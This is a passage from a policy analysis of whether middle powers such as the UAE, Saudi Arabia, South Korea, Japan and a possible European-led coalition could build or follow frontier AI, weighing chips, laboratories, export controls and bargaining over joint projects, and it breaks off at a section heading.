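Only 200 megawatts of the 5 gigawatts are close to running. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that this first phase is almost finished. It would hold about 160,000 to 230,000 H100-equivalents if its computing power per megawatt fell between that of Mistral's site and that of Colossus 2. Zanon (2026) calculates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the whole campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

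If the government seized the first phase, its chips might be enough for a follower until sometime in 2027 or early 2028. But the American engineers who run the site would leave, and the seizure would end the country's main AI strategy, which depends on American companies feeling safe there.

The United States has attached conditions to this hardware from the start. Joshi recounts that after it restricted exports in 2023 because of the Emirates' links with Chinese technology firms, the Emirates cut back on Chinese technology and brought their security standards closer to America's. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia got the same allowance.

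G42's allowance of 35,000 chips comes to about 87,500 H100-equivalents, so G42 would be near the requirement for a follower at the end of 2026 if it received and kept all of them. These chips matter more for independence than Stargate does, because an Emirati company would own them. But they wouldn't be enough for long, and the next batch would need another American approval.

The Emirates also have experience building models. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre, released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models, which it had trained on about 4,000 chips rented from Amazon. The Falcon models it released in 2025 had at most 34 billion parameters. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence developed K2 Think with G42, basing the first version on Alibaba's Qwen.

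Rankings of "sovereign AI" can make the Emirates' position look stronger than it is. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index* reports that the research firm Counterpoint placed the Emirates first in the first half of 2026, citing Falcon. Counterpoint compared national efforts to build and control models. On Artificial Analysis's measure of ability, no Emirati model matches Mistral's.

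Money is less of a problem. According to Joshi, the Emirates have reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. That is almost 30% of Leicht's total for a full program, though some of it went into American companies. Joshi calls such commitments a form of "geopolitical insurance", and they may well secure better treatment from Washington, but Abu Dhabi can't use a stake in a foreign laboratory to train a model.

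### The war with Iran

In March 2026, soon after war broke out in the Gulf, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. An executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano that work at Stargate UAE "never stopped". But Iran had named the campus as a target, and *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Emirates will replace the single ten-square-mile site with a network of smaller, fortified ones.

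A frontier program is still possible if the campus is split up, since a laboratory can spread its experiments over several sites. But costs rise because each site needs its own protection, cooling and grid connection. Hardened buildings probably also take longer to build, and delays are expensive because chips lose much of their value in a few years.

The war also showed that the Gulf states depend on the United States for air defence, which a chip count doesn't measure. They defend their cities and power stations largely with American interceptors. A government that broke with Washington over AI would still need American help to protect its data centres from Iran. France and Japan also depend on American protection to differing degrees, but their data centres are not under drone attack.

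### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has announced far more than it has bought. HUMAIN, the state-backed AI company, aims for 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. In October 2026 it expanded its order from Nvidia to at most 84 megawatts, about 27,000 chips, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). That is 5% of its 2027 target.

Only 6,000 of the chips, about 15,000 H100-equivalents, are due to start arriving in late 2026. The rest, from Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation, would start arriving in mid-2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) notes that the Vera Rubin order isn't final and that Humain depends on American export approvals.

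HUMAIN has reserved 50 of the 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips for an unnamed American client. If it kept the rest, it would have about 12,000 of the 27,000 chips for its own customers and models. The cloud company Nebius has provisionally taken half of the first 100 megawatts at another site, in Neom. Capacity there should become available from the end of 2027. EnterpriseAM explains that HUMAIN needs paying tenants to justify its spending. Tenants make the data centres easier to finance, but they leave HUMAIN less capacity for its own use.

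Saudi Arabia has committed a modest amount of money for such a rich state. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports two loans from a national fund in November, one of up to $293 million for about 25 megawatts of chips and one of up to $373 million for substations and grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, bought 49% of HUMAIN the same month.

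The grid loan is more useful for a solo program, because chips can be added later to a site that has power. But HUMAIN has never trained a model near the frontier. Its best-known model, ALLaM, is mainly for Arabic, and Saudi Arabia has few researchers with relevant experience. It would have to recruit a laboratory, obtain several times the chips it has now ordered, and persuade Washington to approve both the order and its purpose. The National also reports an attack on Riyadh's airport in October, so HUMAIN's sites may need the same protection as the Emirati ones.

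### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada both have excellent researchers, but American companies own much of what those researchers need.

Britain has DeepMind, whose London staff helped build Gemini, but Google owns the models and the chips, and most of the chips are abroad. Ministers can block some foreign takeovers, but the law doesn't cover Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. Even if the government managed to nationalise the London office, it would get exceptional staff without their computers and code, so recruiting them for a new laboratory would work better.

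That laboratory would need chips. Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful public AI computer, has 5,448 chips about as fast as the H100. The government plans to expand public AI compute twentyfold by 2030. Private plans are much larger. In September 2025 Nvidia and its partners announced up to 120,000 Blackwell chips for Britain, some of them for Nscale, a British company. The US government would find it harder to withdraw chips owned by Nscale than chips owned by Microsoft. But Nscale's biggest customers are American, and the British government would have to break their contracts to use the capacity.

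CNAS lists Britain among the few places with working public programs for compute, models and data. That gives it a useful base, but it has no domestic source of replacement chips. The Japanese company SoftBank bought Graphcore, a well-known British AI chip designer, in 2024. Britain could probably assemble a good team within a year, but it could follow the leading developers only as long as the United States let it buy chips.

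Canada's laboratory is Cohere, which sells models to businesses and governments. Cohere has tried to make its models cheap to run, and in 2025 it released Command A, which needs only two data-centre chips. That suits customers who want to keep their data on their own machines. Making models cheap to run is a different aim from keeping up with the leaders on the hardest tasks.

The Canadian government announced C$2 billion for domestic AI compute in 2024 and promised Cohere up to C$240 million of it. Cohere used the support to secure capacity in a new Canadian data centre that CoreWeave, an American company, operates. Canada therefore helped pay for a domestic laboratory's compute, but a foreign company controls the machines. The country has cheap electricity and more than enough researchers to do better, but it would first have to buy its own chips.

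### Japan

CNAS's index lists Japan as a leading investor, and Japanese companies supply wafers, chemicals and machines to chipmakers around the world. So far Japan has used little of that strength to build large models. Chatham House finds that Japan's sovereign AI policy is mostly about productivity and economic growth, and that its agreements with Nvidia involve companies and universities as well as government.

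In Japan, SoftBank had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips by July 2025, but only about 4,000 were Blackwells and the rest were older. A public research institute runs about 6,000 Nvidia H200s. Together they have roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than a single follower needed at the end of 2025. Japan has also spread its compute over telecoms customers, universities and several small developers.

In late 2025, Japan's government was reportedly planning about ¥1 trillion of support over five years for a new domestic developer, with SoftBank and the AI company Preferred Networks involved. That is about $1.3 billion a year, within the range of what a follower might have needed in 2026, but the annual cost could be many times higher by the fifth year. SoftBank, the firm with the best chance of leading a Japanese program, has also invested tens of billions of dollars in the American developer OpenAI.

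Japan's best hope of surviving a cut-off is Rapidus, a state-backed company that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre processors in Hokkaido from 2027. If it succeeds, Japan would have an advanced factory under its own control. But Rapidus has never mass-produced a chip, and IBM, an American company, supplied the basic technology. New factories also usually take time before a large share of their chips work. Japan would need memory chips too. Micron makes some there, but it is an American company subject to US law.

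Japan could become a serious candidate in the 2030s. Its main weakness now is a lack of experience with large models, and by Zeki's count it has fewer AI researchers than Canada or France. To get there sooner, it could put SoftBank's chips and the public money into one laboratory now and start building that experience while Rapidus is still testing its machines.

### India

India has more AI projects than any other country in CNAS's index, and more AI authors and inventors than any country except the United States in Zeki's count. According to Joshi, the government's IndiaAI Mission had 38,000 chips in early 2026, all from American firms. If they all matched the H100, they would have been enough for one follower at the end of 2025.

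But India bought these chips so that the Mission could sell subsidised computing time to many start-ups and universities, and some of them are weaker than an H100. Investment is just as dispersed. Joshi puts total funding for the sector at over $5.5 billion across 1,700 firms, an average of about $3.2 million each. Spreading resources this widely is a reasonable way to encourage new companies, but it is poorly suited to training a frontier model.

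Sarvam, India's best-known developer, is building models that cover all 22 national languages. Patients in rural areas can use them to book appointments and get medical advice over WhatsApp. The models need to be cheap and work on poor connections. If the Indian government wanted to keep up with the frontier, it would have to take chips from services like this or buy more.

One of India's newest supercomputers will be an 8-exaflop machine built with Emirati money and hardware from the American company Cerebras. Its peak speed equals that of 4,000 to 8,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Indian rules will govern the data, but the Emirati company G42 is setting up a network of such facilities that it would build, own and operate for other governments. India would need the goodwill of Abu Dhabi and Washington to expand the machine.

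### Russia, Israel and Taiwan

Russia has already been cut off from advanced chips, which the United States and its allies stopped selling it after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Sber and Yandex have kept training models on chips they already had and others that came through third countries. Yandex and other Russian developers have also built on Alibaba's Qwen. So a state can keep a national AI industry going for years under sanctions, but Russia's has fallen far behind. Russia has cheap electricity and good mathematicians, but many of its AI specialists left after the invasion. China could supply chips if it had any to spare, but Russia would then depend on Beijing.

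Israel has unusually many AI hardware designers. Nvidia's networking business grew out of Mellanox, an Israeli company it bought in 2020, and Nvidia still develops much of that technology in Israel. But American companies employ many of these engineers and own their designs. Israel's own developers, such as AI21 Labs, have built models much smaller than the leading ones, and its public compute is a few thousand chips. Israel depends on American weapons, so it is very unlikely to pursue a program that Washington opposes.

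Taiwan makes nearly all advanced chips but has no laboratory close to the frontier. The processors TSMC makes are American designs, and keeping them would mean stealing from its largest customers. Taiwan could commission its own design, but the factories would still need American machines, software and support. Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel and closed its last nuclear reactor in 2025, so a large data centre would compete with TSMC for power. It also relies on the United States to deter a Chinese attack, and data centres on the island would be within range of Chinese missiles.

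### South Korea, the strongest case

South Korea is the only middle power whose own companies could make the processor, the memory and the package for an AI chip. Rebellions, a Korean chip designer, designed an accelerator that Samsung makes on its 4-nanometre process and fits with high-bandwidth memory. On paper, it performs about as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

A follower's needs are small compared with what these factories can produce. Each Rebellions accelerator uses about 1,300 square millimetres of processor silicon, and a standard wafer has room for nearly 50. Even if half failed, making 100,000 accelerators in a year would take about 350 wafers a month, while advanced factories usually process tens of thousands. The accelerators would also need 400,000 stacks of memory, less than 1% of what Nvidia's chips use in 2026. If a follower needs 400,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents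 at the end of 2028, Samsung could in principle make that many in a year without giving up much other business.

In practice it would be harder. Rebellions designed its chip mainly for running models, and nobody has used it to train one near the frontier. DeepSeek's failed run on Huawei chips shows how much can go wrong when the software is immature. Samsung would also have to improve the chip every year or two, or the program would need ever more electricity to keep up.

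South Korea has also ordered American chips, which could fill the gap. In October 2025 Nvidia announced more than 260,000 for the country: up to 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai, and 60,000 for the internet company Naver. Together they would provide about 620,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough for a follower until 2028 or 2029 if one laboratory had them all.

The chips will take years to arrive. Samsung wants many of its chips for running factories, and Hyundai wants its own for cars and robots. The South Korean government's share would be about 120,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what a follower needs at the end of 2026. It has much less now. In 2025 it funded the purchase of about 13,000 chips, mostly Blackwells, which amount to roughly 28,000 H100-equivalents.

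The laboratories are the weaker part. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build national models and asked them to reach 95% of the performance of the world's best. It dropped two teams in January 2026, including Naver's, after reviewers objected that Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Barring borrowed components forces teams to learn the whole process, which a country building alone needs, though it slows them down at first.

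SK Telecom's A.X K1 shows how far South Korean developers are from the frontier. According to CNAS, the company trained the 519-billion-parameter model for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips. With 33 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the main training phase took about 2 × 10^24 operations. At $2 a chip-hour, it would have cost roughly $4 million to $5 million. Grok 4's training run used about 250 times as much compute. A small team can learn a great deal from a run like A.X K1's, but many problems appear only when tens of thousands of chips work together.

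The other weakness is that the United States can put pressure on Samsung. Its advanced production lines would soon run into trouble without spare parts and engineers from American suppliers. Samsung and SK hynix also sell to American customers and need American permission to equip their factories in China. A Korean president who ordered them to supply a program that Washington opposed would risk the country's largest export industry, although American retaliation could also disrupt the supply of memory for American AI chips.

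South Korea is arguably a stronger candidate than France, even though France has a better laboratory today. Mistral went from three founders to a trillion-parameter model in about three and a half years, and a newcomer would need longer than that to match Korea's memory and chip factories. South Korea could plausibly be following the frontier on its own by about 2030 if it soon gave one laboratory at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, hired engineers who have managed runs of that size, and started training on domestic chips before it had to. Its current program divides a much smaller stock of chips among competing teams.

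## Whether a group of middle powers could do what none can do alone

France has a laboratory that can train a trillion-parameter model, but the country can't make chips. South Korea can make chips, but its laboratories have little experience with large training runs. States like these might leave a joint project together and build frontier AI as a group.

### The Oxford argument for pooling

The most detailed case that middle powers could build frontier AI together is a November 2025 memo from Oxford by Abecassis and colleagues. They call the possible members "AI bridge powers", meaning countries with researchers, data and computers, but not enough of them to stay at the frontier alone.

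Their argument begins with a difference between the cost of running a model and the cost of training it. The cost of running a model rises with the number of people who use it, so each country pays roughly for its own users. Training costs the same however many people use the result, so ten countries that build one model together pay for training once instead of ten times. This premise is sound, and it also applies to experiments and failed runs, which make up most of a developer's research compute.

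The memo then compares a partnership with the alternatives. A foreign government can cut off access to closed models. Open models trail the frontier, and security agencies may stop companies from publishing the best ones. National champions duplicate each other's work and still fall behind. The memo concludes that only a partnership could be competitive, independent and affordable.

A group of middle powers could build frontier AI together only if its members had enough researchers, data and chips, and if their models were good. The memo's claim about researchers rests on the 87 of the 100 most-cited who have ties outside the United States and China, but those ties are weak evidence of how many would join the effort. Its claim about data is more modest and more convincing. Most training text is public, but developers also pay experts to write and correct examples, and members could share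 that cost.

The claim about the models is the weakest. Abecassis and colleagues say that matching American spending is "neither feasible nor necessary" in the short term, and want the partnership to bet on new methods, especially for reasoning and reliability. But their examples of success with less money, DeepSeek and Mistral, follow the leading developers. Leicht also argues that if a better method exists, a leading developer with far more compute will probably find it first.

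### Counting the pooled chips

According to the memo, the G7 countries other than the United States together had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025. That is two to three times what one follower needed at the end of that year, and less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for research. The figure comes from Epoch AI's list of known clusters, which misses a lot of computing power. The list shows 1.08 million H100-equivalents for the whole United States, fewer than OpenAI alone was using two months later.

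The memo relies more on planned machines: Germany's JUPITER, with 24,000 chips, a French supercomputer called Alice Recoque, and five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. The plan has since grown to as many as seven gigafactories, but Brookings doesn't expect the first to operate until about mid-2028. By then OpenAI would have 8.6 million H100-equivalents for research if its compute grows 2.5-fold a year. It would have 28 million if its compute keeps quadrupling each year, but that pace probably can't last that long.

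| Pool in mid-2028, if every site is full | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's research compute |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER and five gigafactories, H100-class chips | 524,000 | 2–6% |
| JUPITER and five gigafactories, Blackwell-class chips | 1.2 million | 4–14% |
| JUPITER and seven gigafactories, Blackwell-class chips | 1.7 million | 6–20% |
| The same seven with chips twice as fast | 3.4 million | 12–39% |

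The pool falls far short of parity in every row of the table. But a follower needs only 3 to 4% of the leader's research compute, and seven gigafactories would provide that much even at the faster growth rate. According to the memo, though, keeping up with a moving frontier would probably take "significantly more investments".

The table is also generous, because it gives the partnership every chip, though the gigafactories' private investors will want paying customers.

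The memo's cost projections are out of date. They put the hardware for the leading cluster at $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. Amazon's New Carlisle site has already cost about $35 billion, though that includes buildings. The memo did warn that its figures were unreliable, and it cited much higher forecasts.

### What governments have pooled so far

Canada joined EuroHPC, the body through which European states buy supercomputers together, in autumn 2026. EuroHPC has 39 member states and a budget of €8.2 billion, according to Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*. Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on JUPITER, and Canada's AI minister told BetaKit, in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, that the C$890 million machine Canada is planning might join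 the network. These states are pooling computing power, but applicants compete for separate slots of time, and a frontier program would need most of the machines at once for months.

On 2 December seven EU states, including France, Germany and Italy, launched a joint non-profit laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports planned resources of more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the American chip designer AMD. Part of that is computing time and engineering help rather than cash.

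The seven states are also considering giving the laboratory 100 million chip-hours a year for five years, equal to about 11,400 chips running constantly. If each chip matched an H100, the five-year total of 500 million hours would be less than the 560 million needed for a single training run the size of Grok 4's. The laboratory isn't trying to match Grok, since it plans to study simulation, new training methods and models of the physical world. But the proposal shows how much computing seven governments were willing to consider sharing at the end of 2026.

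### Leicht's coalition

Leicht designed his $500 billion project for a coalition partly because he thinks no single government could resist American pressure. He expects that pressure to spread from AI to trade and military cooperation.

He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. The EU would bring money and industry, Canada would bring researchers, and Canada and Australia would both provide sites for data centres. He would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts they would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for security. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand could cooperate too. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access at one level below full membership, without a vote.

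A recent diplomatic effort fits this guess. Twenty countries and the EU issued a joint statement in autumn 2026 calling for measures to control frontier models. Canada and Australia signed and Britain did not, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). But the signatories gave up nothing by signing, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed.

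The coalition's developer would work like a private company, with a few powerful founders and offices in several cities. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" with a technical team to deal with the developer, so that officials could raise objections without running it.

Leicht worries most about members leaving. He wants them to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure irreversibly at the start. The governments would own the developer, and any government that pulled out early would lose what it had put in. He models this on Airbus, where states carried the early risk in return for a share of the company.

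He doesn't expect any of this to happen. Cabinets would have to risk their countries' credit on a technology they still consider speculative, at a time when energy and public money are scarce. He thinks the project is worth its price only if Washington restricts access to the best models, and cabinets can't be sure it will. AI may also become more unpopular while voters are paying for the project. He says the European Commission tends to shrink ambitious plans until they're useless. For now he favours access deals with the United States, though he admits they leave other countries dependent on American decisions.

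### The first member to get a better offer

The United States could undermine the coalition by winning over one member. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls, and asks whether anyone could count on Britain to refuse. The offer would cost the American government very little, since private companies would pay for the data centres.

Other members besides Britain are at risk. In the Europe 2031 scenario, according to New Statesman (2026), the United States ranks its allies, putting Britain in the top group as a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and most of Europe in the second. Canada and Australia also belong to Five Eyes, so two of Leicht's three founding members could expect the same offer. Export rules could also divide the EU, as the Biden administration's abandoned framework would have done.

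Brookings would instead let members make their own deals with American and Chinese firms, as long as they didn't divert shared assets or weaken the group's security. Members would have to keep contributing to retain access to the shared models, cheap compute and each other's public contracts. A supermajority would decide how to divide major resources, so no single member could block a decision. This arrangement gives governments less reason to leave, but a state with good American models may stop caring whether the joint ones are any good.

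Leicht's rule is better suited to a project that needs four years of steady funding, but it protects the funding much more than the hardware. Even if a treaty made France forfeit its shares, the operators of a data centre in France would still have to obey the French government.

### Taking France out of the sum

France would probably be the most important technical member of Leicht's initial coalition. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* predicts that Europe will have almost 21 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres by 2031, with 37% of it in France and 9% each in Germany and Norway. Leaving out Norway and adding two announced Canadian projects of 2.4 and 1.2 GW gives the coalition about 23 GW, though this includes a little British capacity and leaves out Australia's smaller projects.

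Suppose the coalition installs all 3 million of Leicht's chips, distributed in proportion to that capacity, and France then leaves and keeps the chips on its soil.

| What the coalition has | With France | Without France |
|---|---|---|
| Combined GDP | $25 trillion | $22 trillion |
| Leicht's $125 billion a year as a share of GDP | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| JUPITER and Mistral's site near Paris when full, H100-equivalents | 58,500 | 24,000 |
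| Expected data-centre capacity in 2031 | 23 GW | 15 GW |
| Leicht's finished project, H100-equivalents | 7–7.5 million | 4.6–4.9 million |
| Best-known laboratory | Mistral | Cohere |

If France left, the remaining members could still afford the project. France's share, in proportion to GDP, would be about $17 billion a year, which the others could cover by raising their contributions by about a sixth. Germany's departure would leave a larger funding gap, about $25 billion a year, but would remove much less data-centre capacity.

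The coalition could also withstand losing a third of the chips. Making up that loss would require compute to grow by half, which takes a leading developer about three and a half months if its compute quadruples every year, or five and a half months if it grows 2.5-fold. The loss would therefore put the coalition about as far behind in compute as a delay of the same length.

The chips and the people would be harder to replace. The remaining members would have to find room for 3 million chips in 15 GW of planned capacity, much of which will belong to American companies. The chips would take up more than a third of that capacity instead of a quarter. The members would also have to queue again for a million chips. Some engineers in Paris would stay there, and France could keep a copy of every model the project had trained so far. A departure in the second year would do more damage than one in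 the fourth, because the project might not yet have a good model or any agents of its own.

The coalition could reduce this risk by limiting the share of chips any country hosts. If France hosted only 15%, its exit would remove about 1.1 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.5 million. But the limit would also push data centres away from the best sites and make the machines harder to use together.

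### One project in many places

During training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of data and must keep combining the updates they compute. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes. Sending that takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second, and 16 seconds over a link ten times as fast. If a training step lasts ten seconds, chips in different countries would be idle most of the time over either link.

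One solution is to let each site train by itself for a while and combine the results less often. If the sites exchanged updates every 100 steps, the slower link would add 160 seconds to 1,000 seconds of work, or 16%. But the sites' copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn a little less from the same amount of computing. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres, but with its own chips and fast network. Europe's public machines, by contrast, have different owners and contain both Nvidia and AMD chips, which need different software.

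Abecassis and colleagues suggest a few core facilities. They also point to a Franco-British collaboration on federated learning, in which each computing centre trains on its own data and shares only the results. This method helps hospitals or factories that can't release their records, but the collaboration is weak evidence about frontier training runs.

Only the largest training runs need such close coordination, since a laboratory can spread its experiments over smaller sites. But for those runs, one country might host a gigawatt site, and the other members would have to accept that the site was not theirs.

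### Chips that still need American permission

The most serious weakness of a middle-power partnership is its dependence on American chips, which the Oxford memo covers in its endnotes. According to one, access to enough computing power "in practice" means American-produced chips. According to another, the gigafactory figures assume that members can keep buying them. The partnership would stop growing if Washington refused an export licence, so by the standard applied to solo programs, it would be no more independent than its members were.

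A coalition would have somewhat more protection than one state against the United States blocking chip sales. At half the installed price, Leicht's order would be worth roughly $140 to 150 billion to Nvidia, which has influence in Washington. Leicht also thinks American officials may let the sales continue because they don't believe the project will succeed. If he's right, the danger of a cutoff grows as the models improve. He would have members threaten to withhold their own chipmaking supplies in return, and he considers this a risky bet.

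Brookings expects pressure well short of a ban, such as licence conditions on chips or stricter terms in cloud contracts. It describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that tells partners membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and nobody has confirmed that the letter was sent. But the wording could also cover a coalition of allies.

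Brookings recommends joint stockpiles and investment in Samsung and Japan's Rapidus, but admits that these wouldn't close the gap at the frontier. They could be enough for a group that only wanted to follow behind the frontier, whose chips Samsung could in principle make. A group with Korean factories, Mistral's engineers, European money and Japanese materials would have most of what each member lacks, though the factories would still need American parts.

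That makes South Korea more valuable to the group than Canada or Australia, but Leicht thinks it is one of the states least likely to join.

### Specialise, share or build

Most policy institutes advise middle powers against attempting anything on this scale. Song and colleagues, writing for the Tony Blair Institute in January 2026, want governments to negotiate access to the best foreign models, use them widely, and keep enough domestic compute for essential services such as health care and defence. The institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026) quotes one of them, Guy Ward-Jackson, who calls national frontier models "a distraction for most governments" because the leaders would overtake them within months. He would rather governments worked on open-source tools and data. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* likewise urges countries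 such as Britain and Canada to collaborate on using AI rather than on building larger models.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) gives states four options: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share capacity with other states, or hedge by using several suppliers. Chatham House doesn't expect the EU to become a frontier leader, but thinks sharing capacity gives it some autonomy and bargaining power. It also expects small groups, such as the Nordic countries, to coordinate more easily than a large bloc. Another Chatham House paper (2026) argues more hopefully that heavy defence spending may give middle powers a chance to catch up.

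Brookings proposes a larger joint effort, aimed at robots and industrial systems in places where buyers care who controls the technology, such as power grids, ports and hospitals. Members would share major training runs and compute but build their own applications. The effort would start with Noetra, a Japanese developer with 44 investors that plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Governments would create demand by committing part of their existing purchasing to it. EU public authorities alone spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a product, capital and binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a rival to the American companies.

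These institutes differ in substance as well as emphasis. Chatham House considers close alignment with Washington rational for some states and cites the Emirates as a success. Brookings fears that such dependence turns into subordination. The Tony Blair Institute sees little lasting value in a model that trails the leaders by months, while Brookings would fund shared models partly so that members could fall back on them. The Brookings plan would cost "several hundred billion dollars" over several years, which is close to Leicht's estimate for a much more ambitious project.

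Timing explains some of the disagreement. The Tony Blair Institute published its advice months before the United States cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, and Brookings published its plan afterwards. The cut-off made negotiated access look less secure. But it alone doesn't justify spending $500 billion, because it lasted less than three weeks and an open model would have covered much of the gap.

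Negotiated access is the least dependable of these options for states that have just left a joint project, because the seller may be the project they left or a government that wanted them to stay. Specialising would give them something to bargain with, but no models of their own.

A shared project that only followed the frontier would cost much less than Leicht's. By the earlier estimate, following could cost $19 to 30 billion a year by 2029 if OpenAI's spending keeps tripling. That would be a heavy burden for one middle power, but only about 0.1% of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia. A group that accepted following would not need 3 million chips or require every member to stay, and it could begin with the seven gigafactories Europe is already planning.

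## Whether members that cannot build alone can still threaten to leave

A state can leave a joint project without building anything, so the other members have to compare everything it could do outside the project with what it gets by staying.

### When leaving beats staying

A member does better by leaving if:

the larger of (pV − C) and F is greater than s

Here p is the chance that a solo program succeeds, V is the value of success, and C is the cost, which the state pays whether or not it succeeds. F is the value of the state's best alternative to both staying in the project and building alone, such as buying access to a foreign company's models, and s is the member's share inside the project.

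The values and chances below are invented, and all sums are in billions of dollars. Suppose success is worth 4,000 and a program costs 500, Leicht's rough estimate of the cost of parity.

| Member | Chance of success alone | Expected gain from building alone |
|---|---|---|
| Middle power | 3% | −380 |
| Any state at break-even | 12.5% | 0 |
| China | 25% | 500 |
| United States | 70% | 2,300 |

Building alone would cost the middle power 500 for an expected return of 120, so its threat to leave and build is not credible even if the project offers it nothing. Building would make sense only if its chance of success were above 12.5%. China would gain by leaving to build if the project offered it less than 500, and the United States would gain if the project offered it less than 2,300.

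The result for the middle power depends heavily on V. If success were worth 20,000, the break-even chance would fall to 2.5%, and a state with a 3% chance would gain 100 on average. Governments that expect AI to transform warfare or the whole economy therefore have more reason to accept a low chance of success. Leicht thinks that if frontier systems make their owners as powerful as states, any reasonable country would want its own "however high the costs". But a state with a 3% chance of success has a 97% chance of losing its money, and few finance ministers would value that gamble at its average gain.

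The example also treats success as all or nothing, but a state could instead build a model that trails the frontier, which would cost less and be worth less. If the leaders' spending tripled every year, the earlier estimate implies that following them would cost $28 to 44 billion in total from 2026 to 2029. At a cost of $40 billion and a 60% chance of success, the model would have to be worth at least $67 billion to the state for the attempt to break even.

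### How much a good alternative adds to a member's share

A member with a good alternative doesn't always get better terms. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains why with a house sale. The owner would accept £50,000 and the buyer would pay up to £70,000, so if both are equally impatient they will probably agree on £60,000. If a second buyer makes the owner a fixed offer of £59,000, the price stays the same, because the first buyer knows the owner would rather take £60,000 from him. If the second offer were £65,000, the first buyer would have to match it.

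According to what economists call the outside-option principle, an alternative affects a deal only if it beats what the party would get anyway. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared this principle with the conventional method, which uses the alternatives as the starting point for dividing the gains. The principle predicted the results better. That is useful support, but governments may bargain differently from people in an experiment because they answer to voters and armies.

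Suppose the United States and China bargain over a joint project worth 3,500, the value of certain success minus the cost of one program.

| How they divide 3,500 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can leave | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Outside-option principle | 2,300 | 1,200 |
| Nash's method | 2,650 | 850 |

The United States could get 2,300 alone, so it would refuse an even split, and China would have to give it 2,300. That would leave China with 1,200. China could get only 500 alone, so its alternative would not change the split, and a threat to leave over a share of 1,200 would be a bluff.

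The conventional method comes from the mathematician John Nash. Each side gets what it would have if the talks failed, which totals 2,800 here, and they divide the remaining 700 equally. Under this method, China benefits from any improvement in its alternative. If better domestic chips raised its chance of success from 25% to 35%, its share would rise from 850 to 1,050, whereas under the outside-option principle it would stay at 1,200.

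The right method depends on whether a party can choose to leave the talks or an outside event can end them. Osborne (2018) draws this distinction in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides. A party will choose to leave only if it gains by leaving, so the others can ignore a threat to leave for a poor alternative. If an outside event might end the talks, each side has to consider what it would be left with, even if that is very little.

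The outside-option principle fits the case where a member demands a larger share while the project is running normally. Nash's method fits better if an election, a court ruling or a security incident could end the project against the members' wishes. A real project would face both dangers, so with these invented numbers the American share would probably fall between 2,300 and 2,650.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that Nash's method can also describe talks in which impatience is the only pressure to settle, provided the starting point is what each side gets while the dispute continues. Muthoo calls this an inside option. For example, the owner of the house can go on living in it while she argues about the price.

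Inside options, meaning what a member receives while a dispute continues, are important for weak members. A member that loses access to the project's models during a dispute will want to settle quickly, while one that keeps access can hold out for longer. A rule preserving access during disputes could therefore help a middle power more than a right to leave.

Impatience can also produce a very unequal split without any threat to leave. When the United States makes the first offer, Osborne's model gives:

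American share = (1 − c) ÷ (1 − u × c)

Here u and c are the fractions of the gain that the United States and China still have after one more round of delay. If the United States loses 1% per round and China loses 2%, the American share is 67%, or about 2,350. That is more than the United States could get by leaving, so it wouldn't need to threaten to leave. Against a middle power that lost 5% per round, the United States would get 84%. A state without frontier models probably loses more from waiting than one whose companies keep releasing them.

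### Leaving to buy or borrow models

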